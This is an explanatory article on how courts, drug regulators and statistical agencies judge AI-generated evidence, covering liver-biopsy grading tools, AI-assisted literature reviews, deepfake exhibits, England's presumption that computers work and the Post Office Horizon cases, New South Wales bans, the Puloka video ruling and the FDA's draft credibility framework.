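# Standards for Admitting AI-Generated Evidence into Regulatory and Official Decisions

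## What AI-generated evidence is and what it means to admit it

AI-generated evidence is information that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced or compiled and that someone offers to an official decision maker to support a finding. The decision maker may be a court hearing a lawsuit, a regulator deciding whether a drug works, or a statistical agency counting workplace injuries. The information may be a grade for a tissue sample, a summary of published medical trials, or a claimed match between two faces. Courts and agencies had evidence rules long before such systems existed, and they wrote most of them for human witnesses, human experts, and ordinary records.

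US officials mostly use the definition of AI that Congress enacted in 2020, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, uses it in draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal courts' evidence rules, also uses it.

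Most of these systems rely on machine learning. Programmers assemble a large set of examples, the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the software's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. They do not write the rules for sorting a scan or a sentence themselves. The resulting software, called a model, takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a score. A model trained on one group of patients may do badly on another. Large language models, which ChatGPT and similar assistants use to answer questions, are trained on enormous quantities of text and write by adding one likely piece of text after another.

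### Measuring, compiling and fabricating

AI systems can produce evidence by measuring or predicting something. Companies testing drugs for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease, need to know whether patients' livers improve. To find out, pathologists grade a small sample of liver: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of the liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Even specialists often disagree on these grades, especially for inflammation and ballooning.

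PathAI, a Boston company, built a tool called AIM-NASH to grade liver biopsies. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how the company built and tested it. PathAI trained one model to pick out the relevant features, using about 500,000 small image patches that pathologists had marked up. It trained a second model on grades from ten liver specialists to turn those features into standard scores. It then tested the tool against a panel of two human readers, with a third to break ties. For fat and scarring, grades made with the tool agreed with the panel's as well as individual pathologists' grades did, within a margin PathAI had set in advance. For inflammation and ballooning, they agreed better. In early 2025 the European agency accepted the tool for use in clinical trials.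 The FDA (2025) followed in December, the first time it had accepted an AI tool for drug development in this way. A pathologist still reviews each slide and accepts or rejects each score. Risk scores and face matches are also AI-generated evidence.

AI can also compile existing research. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Companies seeking its approval usually submit a systematic literature review, which is a search for every relevant study using a set method. In 2025 AstraZeneca used AI to update two such reviews for its cancer drug durvalumab. According to Fox, Stewart and colleagues, in *Can AI-Assisted SLRs Meet HTA Standards?*, one program screened titles and abstracts, and another suggested which full papers met the criteria, while people made every final choice. ChatGPT then extracted data from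 the papers and appraised their quality.

NICE raised only minor questions about method. The outside academics who check company submissions for it judged the reviews' methods appropriate but wanted more transparency about extraction and appraisal. This account comes from participants, who were employees of AstraZeneca and the consultancy OPEN Health. Such cases are also rare. In *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews*, Yap, Awasthi and colleagues found confirmed AI use in only 5 of 142 cancer submissions to NICE from 2022 to 2025, all of it in literature reviews. Their count would miss any company that used AI without mentioning it.

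Two numbers matter whenever a system sorts cases into yes and no. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. AstraZeneca's screening software had a sensitivity of 100%, so it kept every relevant study, and a false positive rate of 12.6% to 15.2%. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the records in one of the two reviews were relevant. For every 1,000 records in that review, the software kept all 257 or so relevant ones and about 113 of the 743 irrelevant ones, which people had to remove later. The company chose to accept the extra records because nobody looks for a study that the software has dropped, while an irrelevant one only takes some time to read. Software that kept every record would also have a sensitivity of 100%, so a reader needs both numbers.

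Finally, AI can fabricate evidence that someone passes off as genuine. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in California, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed videos that appeared to show a witness speaking. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the order by Judge Victoria Kolakowski, who noted that the footage looped, the face lacked expression and the mouth did not match the words. She compared the videos with another exhibit that seemed to show the real woman and concluded that they were deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people. She ended the plaintiffs' case as a sanction. She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

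Other judges may not have such obvious clues. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, calls the *Mendones* video primitive by current standards, and Heaton's organisation, CivAI, made a more convincing version with a popular consumer tool.

Guidance for US judges separates these situations by whether the party disclosed the use of AI. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence* calls material "acknowledged" when a party openly presents it as the work of AI, and "unacknowledged" when it may have been altered to mislead. Thomson Reuters gives accident reconstruction videos as an example of the first kind and fabricated receipts as an example of the second. The liver grades and the literature reviews were acknowledged, and the *Mendones* videos were not. The distinction doesn't depend on the tool, so an expert who secretly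 had a chatbot write a report would also be offering unacknowledged AI evidence.

When a party discloses that AI generated a piece of evidence, the decision maker has to determine whether the system is reliable enough for the purpose. If the evidence is instead a suspected fake, the question is whether it is what the party offering it says it is, which lawyers call authentication.

### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

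Admissibility is whether a decision maker may consider a piece of evidence. Weight is how much the evidence, once admitted, should influence the decision. A blurred photograph of a car may be admissible and still prove little about who was driving. The proponent is the party that offers the evidence, such as a litigant, a drug company or an agency's own staff. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a point, and the party with that burden loses the point if the evidence on each side is equally strong.

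For most questions of admissibility in US federal courts, the proponent must show that the necessary facts are more likely than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Any probability above 50% is enough, so a judge who thinks a laboratory method is 55% likely to be reliable should find that the proponent has met the standard. This finding determines only whether the jury will hear the evidence. To convict someone of a crime, the jury must still find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

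To authenticate a recording, its proponent normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, even if the judge has doubts.

Courts sometimes confuse admissibility with weight. The Advisory Committee reports that many judges had treated the requirements for expert testimony as matters of weight and left them to juries. This mistake lets unreliable methods reach the jury on the theory that jurors can discount them. A 2023 amendment added the more-likely-than-not standard to the rule on experts, and in May 2026 the Committee recommended publishing for comment a proposal to add a similar sentence to the general rule on admissibility.

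### Courts, regulators and statistical agencies

In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence to admit and the jury weighs it. Federal judges use the Daubert test to decide whether an expert's method is reliable. The Committee has postponed action on a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Judges depend heavily on the opposing side to find faults in evidence, although Kolakowski noticed the *Mendones* fakes herself while reviewing a request to decide the case without a trial.

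Regulators have no jury, so the same reviewers decide both whether to consider an item in a company's file and how much it proves. They can also ask for more information. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company would discuss its testing plan for an AI model with the agency before carrying it out, and reviewers might request very little about a low-risk model and a great deal about a high-risk one. The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee negotiated with PathAI over the exact wording of AIM-NASH's permitted use, which drug regulators call the context of use.

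NICE works in a similar way, with an outside group to criticise the file and a committee to decide. Its *Durvalumab in combination for neoadjuvant and adjuvant treatment* (2026), a set of slides for the committee, records that the outside group found AstraZeneca's economic model biased in its survival estimates and asked for a different type of model, which the company then built. Litigants seldom get to remake their evidence to a judge's specification. The company is still responsible for its evidence, since NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* holds submitting organisations accountable for everything they submit and requires them to declare any use of AI.

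A statistical agency usually both produces and judges its own evidence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short written accounts of workplace injuries and assigns each one a set of codes. For a janitor who slipped on a wet floor and broke an arm, there are codes for the occupation, the fracture, the arm and the fall. The bureau's *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* describes how staff once coded every account by hand. By the 2023 survey, a machine-learning system was assigning 72% to 89% of the codes, depending on the category, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

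No opposing party challenges those codes before they go into the national figures, so the bureau has to check them itself. Bureau of Labor Statistics slides describe how staff compare the codes with a gold standard, a set of cases whose correct codes they have carefully determined, and hold back a sample of cases to keep checking the system. Human coding is also far from perfect, since two of the bureau's experts agreed only about 70% of the time when they coded the same accounts.

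### Why AI output is awkward as evidence

Courts test a witness mainly by cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer asks how the witness knows what they claim. A lawyer cannot cross-examine software. An expert who has studied the system can answer questions about how it works, but a technician who only ran it cannot. The Advisory Committee notes that an opponent could still challenge the output with test data, its own expert or examples of the system contradicting itself, but it regards the loss of cross-examination as a real concern.

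The reasoning behind an output may also be opaque. A large model can have billions of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a reason that a person could read and dispute. The FDA recommends that companies describe in detail how they developed a model, partly because it is hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. A language model's explanation of its own output is a weak remedy because it is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the output.

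Secrecy is a different obstacle. A system's developers may understand it well but refuse to show it to anyone, usually to protect a product, so opponents cannot run their own tests. A draft note to Rule 707 suggests that judges consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences.

A developer can also replace a model with a new version under the same name, and the error rates it measured on the old version may no longer hold. For this reason, the European agency's acceptance of AIM-NASH covers only the "locked" version that PathAI tested, and a major change might require a new application. Even a locked model may lose accuracy if its inputs change and no longer resemble its training data, a problem the FDA calls data drift.

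Language models can produce false statements that read as fluently and confidently as true ones, an error known as hallucination. Hallucinated case citations have appeared in court filings, and in the durvalumab reviews, Fox and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 3.2% to 4.3% in the data that ChatGPT extracted. An invented figure in a table looks just like a real one, so a reviewer can catch it only by checking the original paper.

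## Trust by default, ban by default, or proof by the party offering the evidence

Checking AI output takes time, expertise and access to the system, and a court or agency may have none of these. Courts and agencies therefore need a rule for output that nobody has shown to be accurate or inaccurate. They can accept the output unless an opponent casts doubt on it, refuse it regardless of quality, or refuse it until the proponent proves that it is reliable enough for the purpose. English criminal courts accept computer evidence by default. In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales keeps most text written by generative AI out of witness evidence. Many US rules on expert evidence put the burden on the proponent, and a murder trial in Washington State shows how close this burden can come to a ban.

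### England's presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, England used to require a party relying on a statement in a computer-produced document to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault made no difference to the document.

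In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, advised Parliament to repeal the section without replacing it. It reasoned that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a party can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the party relying on the evidence then has to prove that it was.

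In principle, this requires a defendant to show only that a fault was possible. The Post Office prosecutions show how hard that could be in practice. Around 2000 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered their transactions, and the software calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

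Because of the presumption, prosecutors could put the Horizon figure before the court without first proving that the system had calculated it correctly. The defendant had to point to some sign of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. A defendant who could not get those records had little to offer except a denial, so the court took the shortfall as real. Prosecutors still had to prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt, but the court already accepted that money was missing, and the sub-postmaster was the obvious suspect. Many defendants pleaded guilty.

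In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose what it knew about them. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and that its reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026.

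It's debatable how much of this to blame on the presumption. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her 2010 trial with the help of an expert, and the jury still convicted her. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew would have damaged a defence under almost any rule. But a real duty to prove that Horizon worked would have raised the question with the organisations that could answer it before the convictions, not years afterwards.

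Horizon also undermined the Law Commission's reasoning, because its false shortfalls were not obvious and looked exactly like real ones. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on the Commission's mistakes from the start, and points to a bug in the court service's own software that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost.

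The presumption fits AI even less well than it fits accounting software. When a face-matching system wrongly matches 2% of strangers, it is still working as its developers built it to, so a court can infer almost nothing about whether a particular match is right from knowing that the system was working properly that day. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), of the PROBabLE Futures research project, put a related argument to the ministry in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*. In the summary, the project describes both section 69 and the presumption as "simply outdated" now that police and courts use systems whose outputs are probabilities. Reinstating section 69 word for word would not solve this problem.

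The Ministry of Justice sought evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In the press release announcing the exercise (Ministry of Justice, 2025), the minister Sarah Sackman criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, Horizon-style accounts and automated fraud detection. It would exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs, video and breathalyser readouts. The narrow scope has a practical reason, since computer evidence appears in huge numbers of routine prosecutions, including driving offences. But the breathalyser is an odd exclusion, because it calculates a reading from a breath sample, much as Horizon calculated a balance from a branch's transactions.

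The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course" and had not done so by September 2026. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, supported an amendment that would set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. The House of Lords debated the subject on 10 March 2026, when Lord Beamish backed an amendment from Lady Chakrabarti and cited Horizon. In the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one peer regretted that the outcome "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". He may mean repeal, but his wording is too vague to commit the government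 to much.

### Bans in New South Wales and Washington State

In November 2024 Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, issued a practice note (procedural instructions for court users) on generative AI. An amended version took effect in February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Chief Justice's note for that court.

Under the note, nobody may use generative AI to write the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must include a statement that nobody used generative AI in these ways. Lawyers may use AI for preparatory work, and in exceptional cases the court may allow it for an exhibit. The note does not cover spelling and grammar correction, transcription, translation, ordinary search engines or dedicated legal research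 software.

By default, the note bans experts from using generative AI to draft any part of a report, but the court can give permission. An expert who applies must tell the court how they plan to use AI, which program and version they have chosen, what benefit they expect and which documents they will feed into it. An expert who gets permission must identify the parts of the report that drew on AI and normally attach a record of the prompts and settings. Applicants do not have to say how often the program is wrong. A judge can always ask, but an expert could meet every stated requirement without having tested the program.

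Bell wanted to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of legal work (Neilson, 2024, *‘Not a substitute’*). Lawyers who break the rule risk being held in contempt of court and losing the evidence. The original note barred lawyers from putting certain confidential material into any AI program. After they objected, Bell amended it to allow programs that keep the material private and do not train on it (Neilson, 2025, *AI ban in NSW courtrooms bends to pressure*). He has been firmer on evidence, calling himself "unapologetic" about taking a more cautious approach than other jurisdictions, although he accepted that better technology might meet some of his concerns (Lawyers Weekly, *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*).

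In *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025), Bell invited lawyers to comment on the note by December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still marked the note as under review in June 2026. Meanwhile, the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the ban from January, as the Land and Environment Court and several other bodies in the state had done.

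Other courts rely on disclosure and checking instead of banning AI. Neighbouring Victoria's Supreme Court lets court users work with AI but may sanction lawyers who cite AI output without verifying it, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the instruction follows a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure.

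*State v. Puloka*, a Washington case from 2024, came close to a ban in a different way. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, but the footage was blurry. The defence hired a videographer, who ran the footage through Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that sharpens and enlarges video, and then through an Adobe editing program. The prosecution objected to the result.

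Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes the hearing in detail. The defence's expert had no forensic training, and he admitted that he did not know which videos the developer had used to train the model or whether the program used generative AI. The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so software had produced roughly 15 of every 16 that the jury would see. He added that the program had also removed information the camera had recorded. Older methods of enlarging an image add pixels too, but they calculate each one from its neighbours with a fixed formula, so another analyst can repeat the calculation.

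Washington uses the Frye test, which requires a party offering evidence from a novel scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that the defence had not shown that those analysts accepted the technique. He also found that the video failed the state's rules on expert testimony and unfair prejudice. In his view, it used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there, and admitting it risked a "trial within a trial" about how the program worked.

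His concern has some theoretical support. Resch cites a 2024 paper proving that when image-restoration models produce more realistic pictures, the minimum uncertainty about the real scene goes up. A sharper video may therefore be less faithful, and jurors could not tell by looking.

The jury watched the original footage and convicted Puloka in May 2024. Nobody at the hearing offered tests of how accurately the program restores blurred footage, so no one can say whether the jury missed anything useful.

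Strictly speaking, the defence in *Puloka* failed to meet its burden of proof, but every proponent will fail in the same way if no forensic body has tested the type of tool they used. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* predicts that courts will keep excluding such evidence unless they learn more about what goes into the models. The case also shows a difficulty with the English ministry's proposal, because the original video, captured by a phone, and the enhanced one, mostly generated by software, are both "video footage".

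### Arguments for and against a ban

A court that bans all AI-generated evidence avoids the expense of hearings like the one in *Puloka*, which required an expert on each side and a judge willing to learn about pixel interpolation. Without a ban, the next hearing about a different program would require the same. A ban is also predictable, since a lawyer in Sydney knows before drafting an affidavit what the court will reject.

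A judge who assesses each tool separately also has to follow technical testimony, and a confident expert may use impressive jargon to get an unsound tool admitted. A ban avoids this risk. Draft EU rules on drug manufacturing would likewise keep generative AI out of critical uses.

A court still has to interpret technical terms, however, when it decides what the ban covers. The New South Wales note applies only to generative AI, and the videographer in *Puloka* could not say whether his own program was generative. He described it as a way to "intelligently scale up" the footage. A tool that only returns a risk score or a face match probably falls outside the note, although a mistaken match could do far more harm than a chatbot's rewording of a character reference. The note is also hard to enforce. Judges usually can't tell from an affidavit's wording whether a chatbot helped to write it, so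 the court has to rely on the signed statement and the threat of contempt.

A more serious objection is that a ban excludes accurate evidence along with inaccurate evidence, whoever offers it. In *Puloka*, the party offering the evidence was a defendant facing life in prison. Exclusion can also keep out evidence that would help defendants, although people often think of it as protecting them.

Excluding the AI does not remove error from the decision, because the decision maker then relies on people, who also make errors. Pathologists often disagree about the same liver biopsy, as do expert coders about the same workplace injury. Lawyers commonly draft their clients' affidavits and can embellish a witness's evidence without any software. A fair assessment would compare the tool's errors with those of whatever would replace it, and a blanket ban leaves no room for that.

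This objection is decisive against a permanent ban on tools that tests have shown to be better than the alternative. It has much less force against a temporary ban on untested tools, because the court doesn't know whether the ban excludes good evidence or bad.

### What the error rate does to each rule

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. When a tool flags a case, the ratio is the tool's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means the flag is worthless as evidence, because the tool is equally likely to flag a case whether the claim is true or false.

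Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 claims and knows from past audits that about 100 of them are fraudulent. Before looking at evidence about a particular claim, it should put the chance of fraud at 10%, a starting figure called the prior. The agency has a tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5.

To update the prior, the agency writes it as odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which become 47.5 to 9, or about 84%. Counting claims gives the same answer. The tool flags 95 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 18 of the 900 honest ones, so 95 of the 113 flagged claims, or about 84%, are fraudulent.

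Now suppose the developer measured the 2% false positive rate on a different group of claimants, and the rate among the claimants in this example is 20%. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.75, and the odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent fall to 4.75 to 9, a probability of about 35%. The tool still flags 95 fraudulent claims, but it also flags 180 honest ones. An official looking at a single flagged file would see no difference between the two situations.

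If the agency excludes the tool, its estimate of the probability of fraud stays at 10% for every claim. Suppose it has no other evidence and penalises a claimant whenever fraud is more likely than not. Its mistakes per 1,000 claims would be as follows.

| Rule | If the false positive rate is 2% | If it is really 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust by default | 18 honest people penalised, 5 frauds missed | 180 honest people penalised, 5 frauds missed |
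| Ban by default | 100 frauds missed | 100 frauds missed |
| Proof by the proponent, with the true rate known | 18 honest people penalised, 5 frauds missed | 100 frauds missed |

If the advertised false positive rate is right, trusting the tool leads to 23 mistakes and banning it leads to 100. If the rate is really 20%, trusting it leads to 185 mistakes, while banning it still leads to 100. The two rules lead to the same number of mistakes at a false positive rate of about 10.6%, where a flagged case is 50% likely to be fraud. The agency doesn't need an exact rate to choose well, as long as it knows whether the rate is above or below 10.6% for the people it is judging.

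That assumes that missing a fraud is as bad as wrongly penalising someone, and most people would disagree. If the agency wanted to be 95% sure before acting, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.6%, so even the advertised 2% would be too high. The maximum acceptable rate also depends on how common fraud is. Where only 1% of claims are fraudulent, a claim flagged by the tool with the 2% rate has a 32% chance of being fraudulent.

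The table omits some of what is lost by excluding evidence. Even a ratio of 4.75 is useful alongside other evidence. Suppose a tip-off about a claim is five times as likely if the claim is fraudulent, and is independent of the tool's result. The tip-off alone raises the estimated probability of fraud from 10% to 36%, and the weak flag raises it further to about 73%. A court that knew the true rate might therefore admit the flag and give it modest weight.

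Exclusion also discards results that clear people. If the tool does not flag a claim, the chance of fraud falls from 10% to about 0.6% if the false positive rate is 2%, or 0.7% if it is 20%. If the sensitivity figure is right, an honest claimant could use that result even if the agency had badly misjudged the false positive rate.

The English presumption treats the chance of a false shortfall as close to zero until the defendant shows otherwise. A Horizon figure then has an enormous likelihood ratio, which outweighs almost any prior belief in a sub-postmaster's honesty. A ban treats the ratio as 1, as though the tool gave no information. Both rules assume a likelihood ratio that should be measured.

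Of the three rules, only proof by the party offering the evidence requires a measurement of the system's reliability, but a court can easily apply it badly. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 was a rule of this kind, and very little evidence could satisfy it. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. A similar witness could have said the same in good faith about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, because its errors were invisible to an ordinary user.

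A useful version of the rule must explicitly require information about errors. Resch suggests that lawyers facing AI-enhanced video demand the exact software version and settings, the error rates, and tests on footage with similar lighting, resolution and motion blur. Those tests guard against the mistake in the worked example, where the 2% rate was accurate but came from the wrong population.

The burden of proof will sometimes fall on a party that can't easily meet it. The Post Office could have investigated Horizon's faults, since it ran the system and employed the supplier. Puloka's lawyers could not make Topaz's developer explain how it had trained its model, but they could have measured the program's errors without its help. An expert could film staged scenes with a good camera, blur copies of the footage until they resembled the bystander's video, run them through the program, and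 count how often the restored details differed from the originals.

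## The FDA's draft rules for AI in drug submissions

A drug company is usually in a better position than Puloka's lawyers to prove that its AI works. It runs the trials that supply much of the data, it can pay for tests, and it can ask the regulator in advance how much proof would be enough. US law requires the company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it bears the burden of proof whether or not it used AI. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how a company could meet that burden when part of its evidence comes from an AI model.

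Guidance of this kind doesn't bind anyone. The FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a company may take a different approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. The agency also marked every page of the draft "Not for Implementation".

The FDA already had hundreds of submissions to learn from when it drafted the rules. *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that officials counted three drug submissions with AI or machine-learning components in 2018 and 170 in 2022. The agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), which reviews most medicines, received over 500 between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. *FDA officials* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the total had passed 1,000 by October 2025, and that 248 applications to begin testing a drug in people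 had AI components in 2024.

Officials were still giving a total of "over 1,000" in mid-2026. Abdoo (2026), in *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*, attributed that total to CDER and the centre for biological products together, whereas the earlier report had credited CDER alone. The figure is probably a round number that nobody has updated, so it doesn't show that growth has stopped.

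These totals are also a poor measure of how much the FDA relied on AI, because a model that helps recruit patients counts the same as one that measures whether the drug worked. Anindita Saha, an FDA official, gave more detail at a June 2026 conference, which Eglovitch (2026) covered in *DIA*. Most of the submissions concerned cancer, and companies used AI in trials to select patients, predict outcomes and establish endpoints, the results used to judge a drug. Saha said the agency could not publish everything about the submissions because some of the information is confidential.

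### What the draft covers

The draft applies to AI that produces information or data to support a decision about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug for people or animals. It covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. A company might use AI to sort reports of side effects, or to predict how the body will process a drug, which could reduce the number of animal studies.

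The FDA left out two uses of AI, one of which is drug discovery, where a company might use AI to find a promising molecule. The FDA does not give a reason, but the omission makes sense because a model's proposal is not evidence about the molecule, and the company still has to test it in the laboratory, in animals and in people.

The draft's other exclusion is AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, including by drafting regulatory submissions, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This exclusion is harder to defend because a language model that misstates a trial result in a summary could mislead a reviewer, even if the trial was sound. The reviewer could find the mistake by checking the underlying data, but the draft has no advice on how the company should prevent it. The FDA encourages companies to ask if they are unsure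 whether the guidance covers a use.

### Four problems with AI

The FDA describes four problems with using AI in drug submissions. Training data vary in quality, size and how well they represent the relevant patients, which can bias a model's results. Complex models are hard to understand. The accuracy of a model's output may be difficult to measure or interpret once the model is in use. Data drift may also make a model less accurate over time.

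For the data problem, the FDA recommends data that are "fit for use", meaning relevant to the question, accurate, complete and traceable to their source. On opacity, it asks the company to describe how it built the model but not to explain each output, and it does not favour any type of model. A company could therefore rely on an opaque model if the model performed well enough in testing, whereas the judge in *Puloka* counted opacity against the enhanced video.

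### The seven steps

The FDA proposes that a company take seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan to establish that the model's output is credible for that context of use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
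7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In the draft rules, credibility means trust in a model's performance for one context of use, based on evidence the company collects. A company that wants to use the same model for another purpose needs evidence for that purpose.

Model risk is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. The FDA combines two ratings to assess it, and the risk rises when either rating rises. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be, and the FDA recommends also considering how probable that harm is. The company rates decision consequence without regard to the model.

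The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials the company kept every participant in a clinic for 24 hours after the dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For a new trial, the company proposes using an AI model to predict each person's risk from laboratory results and other characteristics recorded at the start. Participants with a low predicted risk would go home after the dose, based on that prediction alone.

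Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to examine images of every vial and detect any with the wrong volume. A nurse might be unable to draw the full labelled amount from an underfilled vial, or might combine several vials to make up one dose. Before releasing a batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials by another method.

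| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can skip inpatient monitoring? | Do the vials meet the specified volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Measured volume of a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

Sampling lowers Drug B's model risk to medium, but how much protection it gives depends on the fault. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch. If a blocked nozzle has underfilled half the vials, the chance that all 20 are fine is about one in a million. If an intermittent fault has underfilled 1 vial in 100, the chance that the sample misses it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The AI system is almost the only check on scattered faults, so a "low" rating for its influence seems too low. The FDA does not give a sample size or discuss the difference between these faults.

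Drug B is still less worrying. Its AI system examines every vial, while sampling covers only a few, so a patient who gets a vial the system missed is no worse off than if the manufacturer had relied on sampling alone. Drug A's model, however, removes a protection that every participant used to have. If 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and the model has a sensitivity of 95%, it would miss about one of them, and that person would go home. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the person could get treatment and what the other participants gain from avoiding a night in a clinic.

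The FDA says performance criteria should be stricter when the risk is higher, and it expects companies to discuss them with its staff. It does not set a maximum error rate for either example or for high-risk models in general. This lets the standard fit each case, but a company cannot tell from the draft alone whether its model would pass.

### Where the idea of model risk came from

The FDA adapted the first three steps from V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Verification means checking that software solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that its answers match reality. The standard covers physics-based computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses on an implant. A manufacturer using such a simulation defines the question and the context of use, then rates influence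 and consequence to decide how much checking the simulation needs.

The approach works well for AI because model risk depends on the decision and the other evidence, not on whether the software contains equations or trained parameters. The checking methods suit AI less well. Engineers who simulate an implant rely on physical laws that they have reason to trust beyond the cases they tested, whereas a machine-learning model has only the patterns in its training data, which may not hold for a new group of patients. The FDA therefore took the question, context of use and risk rating from the standard, but its own advice on credibility plans concentrates on data.

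### What goes into a credibility plan

The company's plan should describe the following, in more or less detail depending on the risk:

- The model, including its inputs and outputs, its type, the features of the data it uses, its parameters and the reason for choosing this approach.
- The development data, including how the company collected, processed and labelled them, and why they suit the context of use.
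- The training, including the learning method, the measures of performance, any existing model on which the company built, and the steps it took to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples too closely.
- The evaluation, including how the company tested the finished model on separate data, how uncertain the results are and what limitations the model has.

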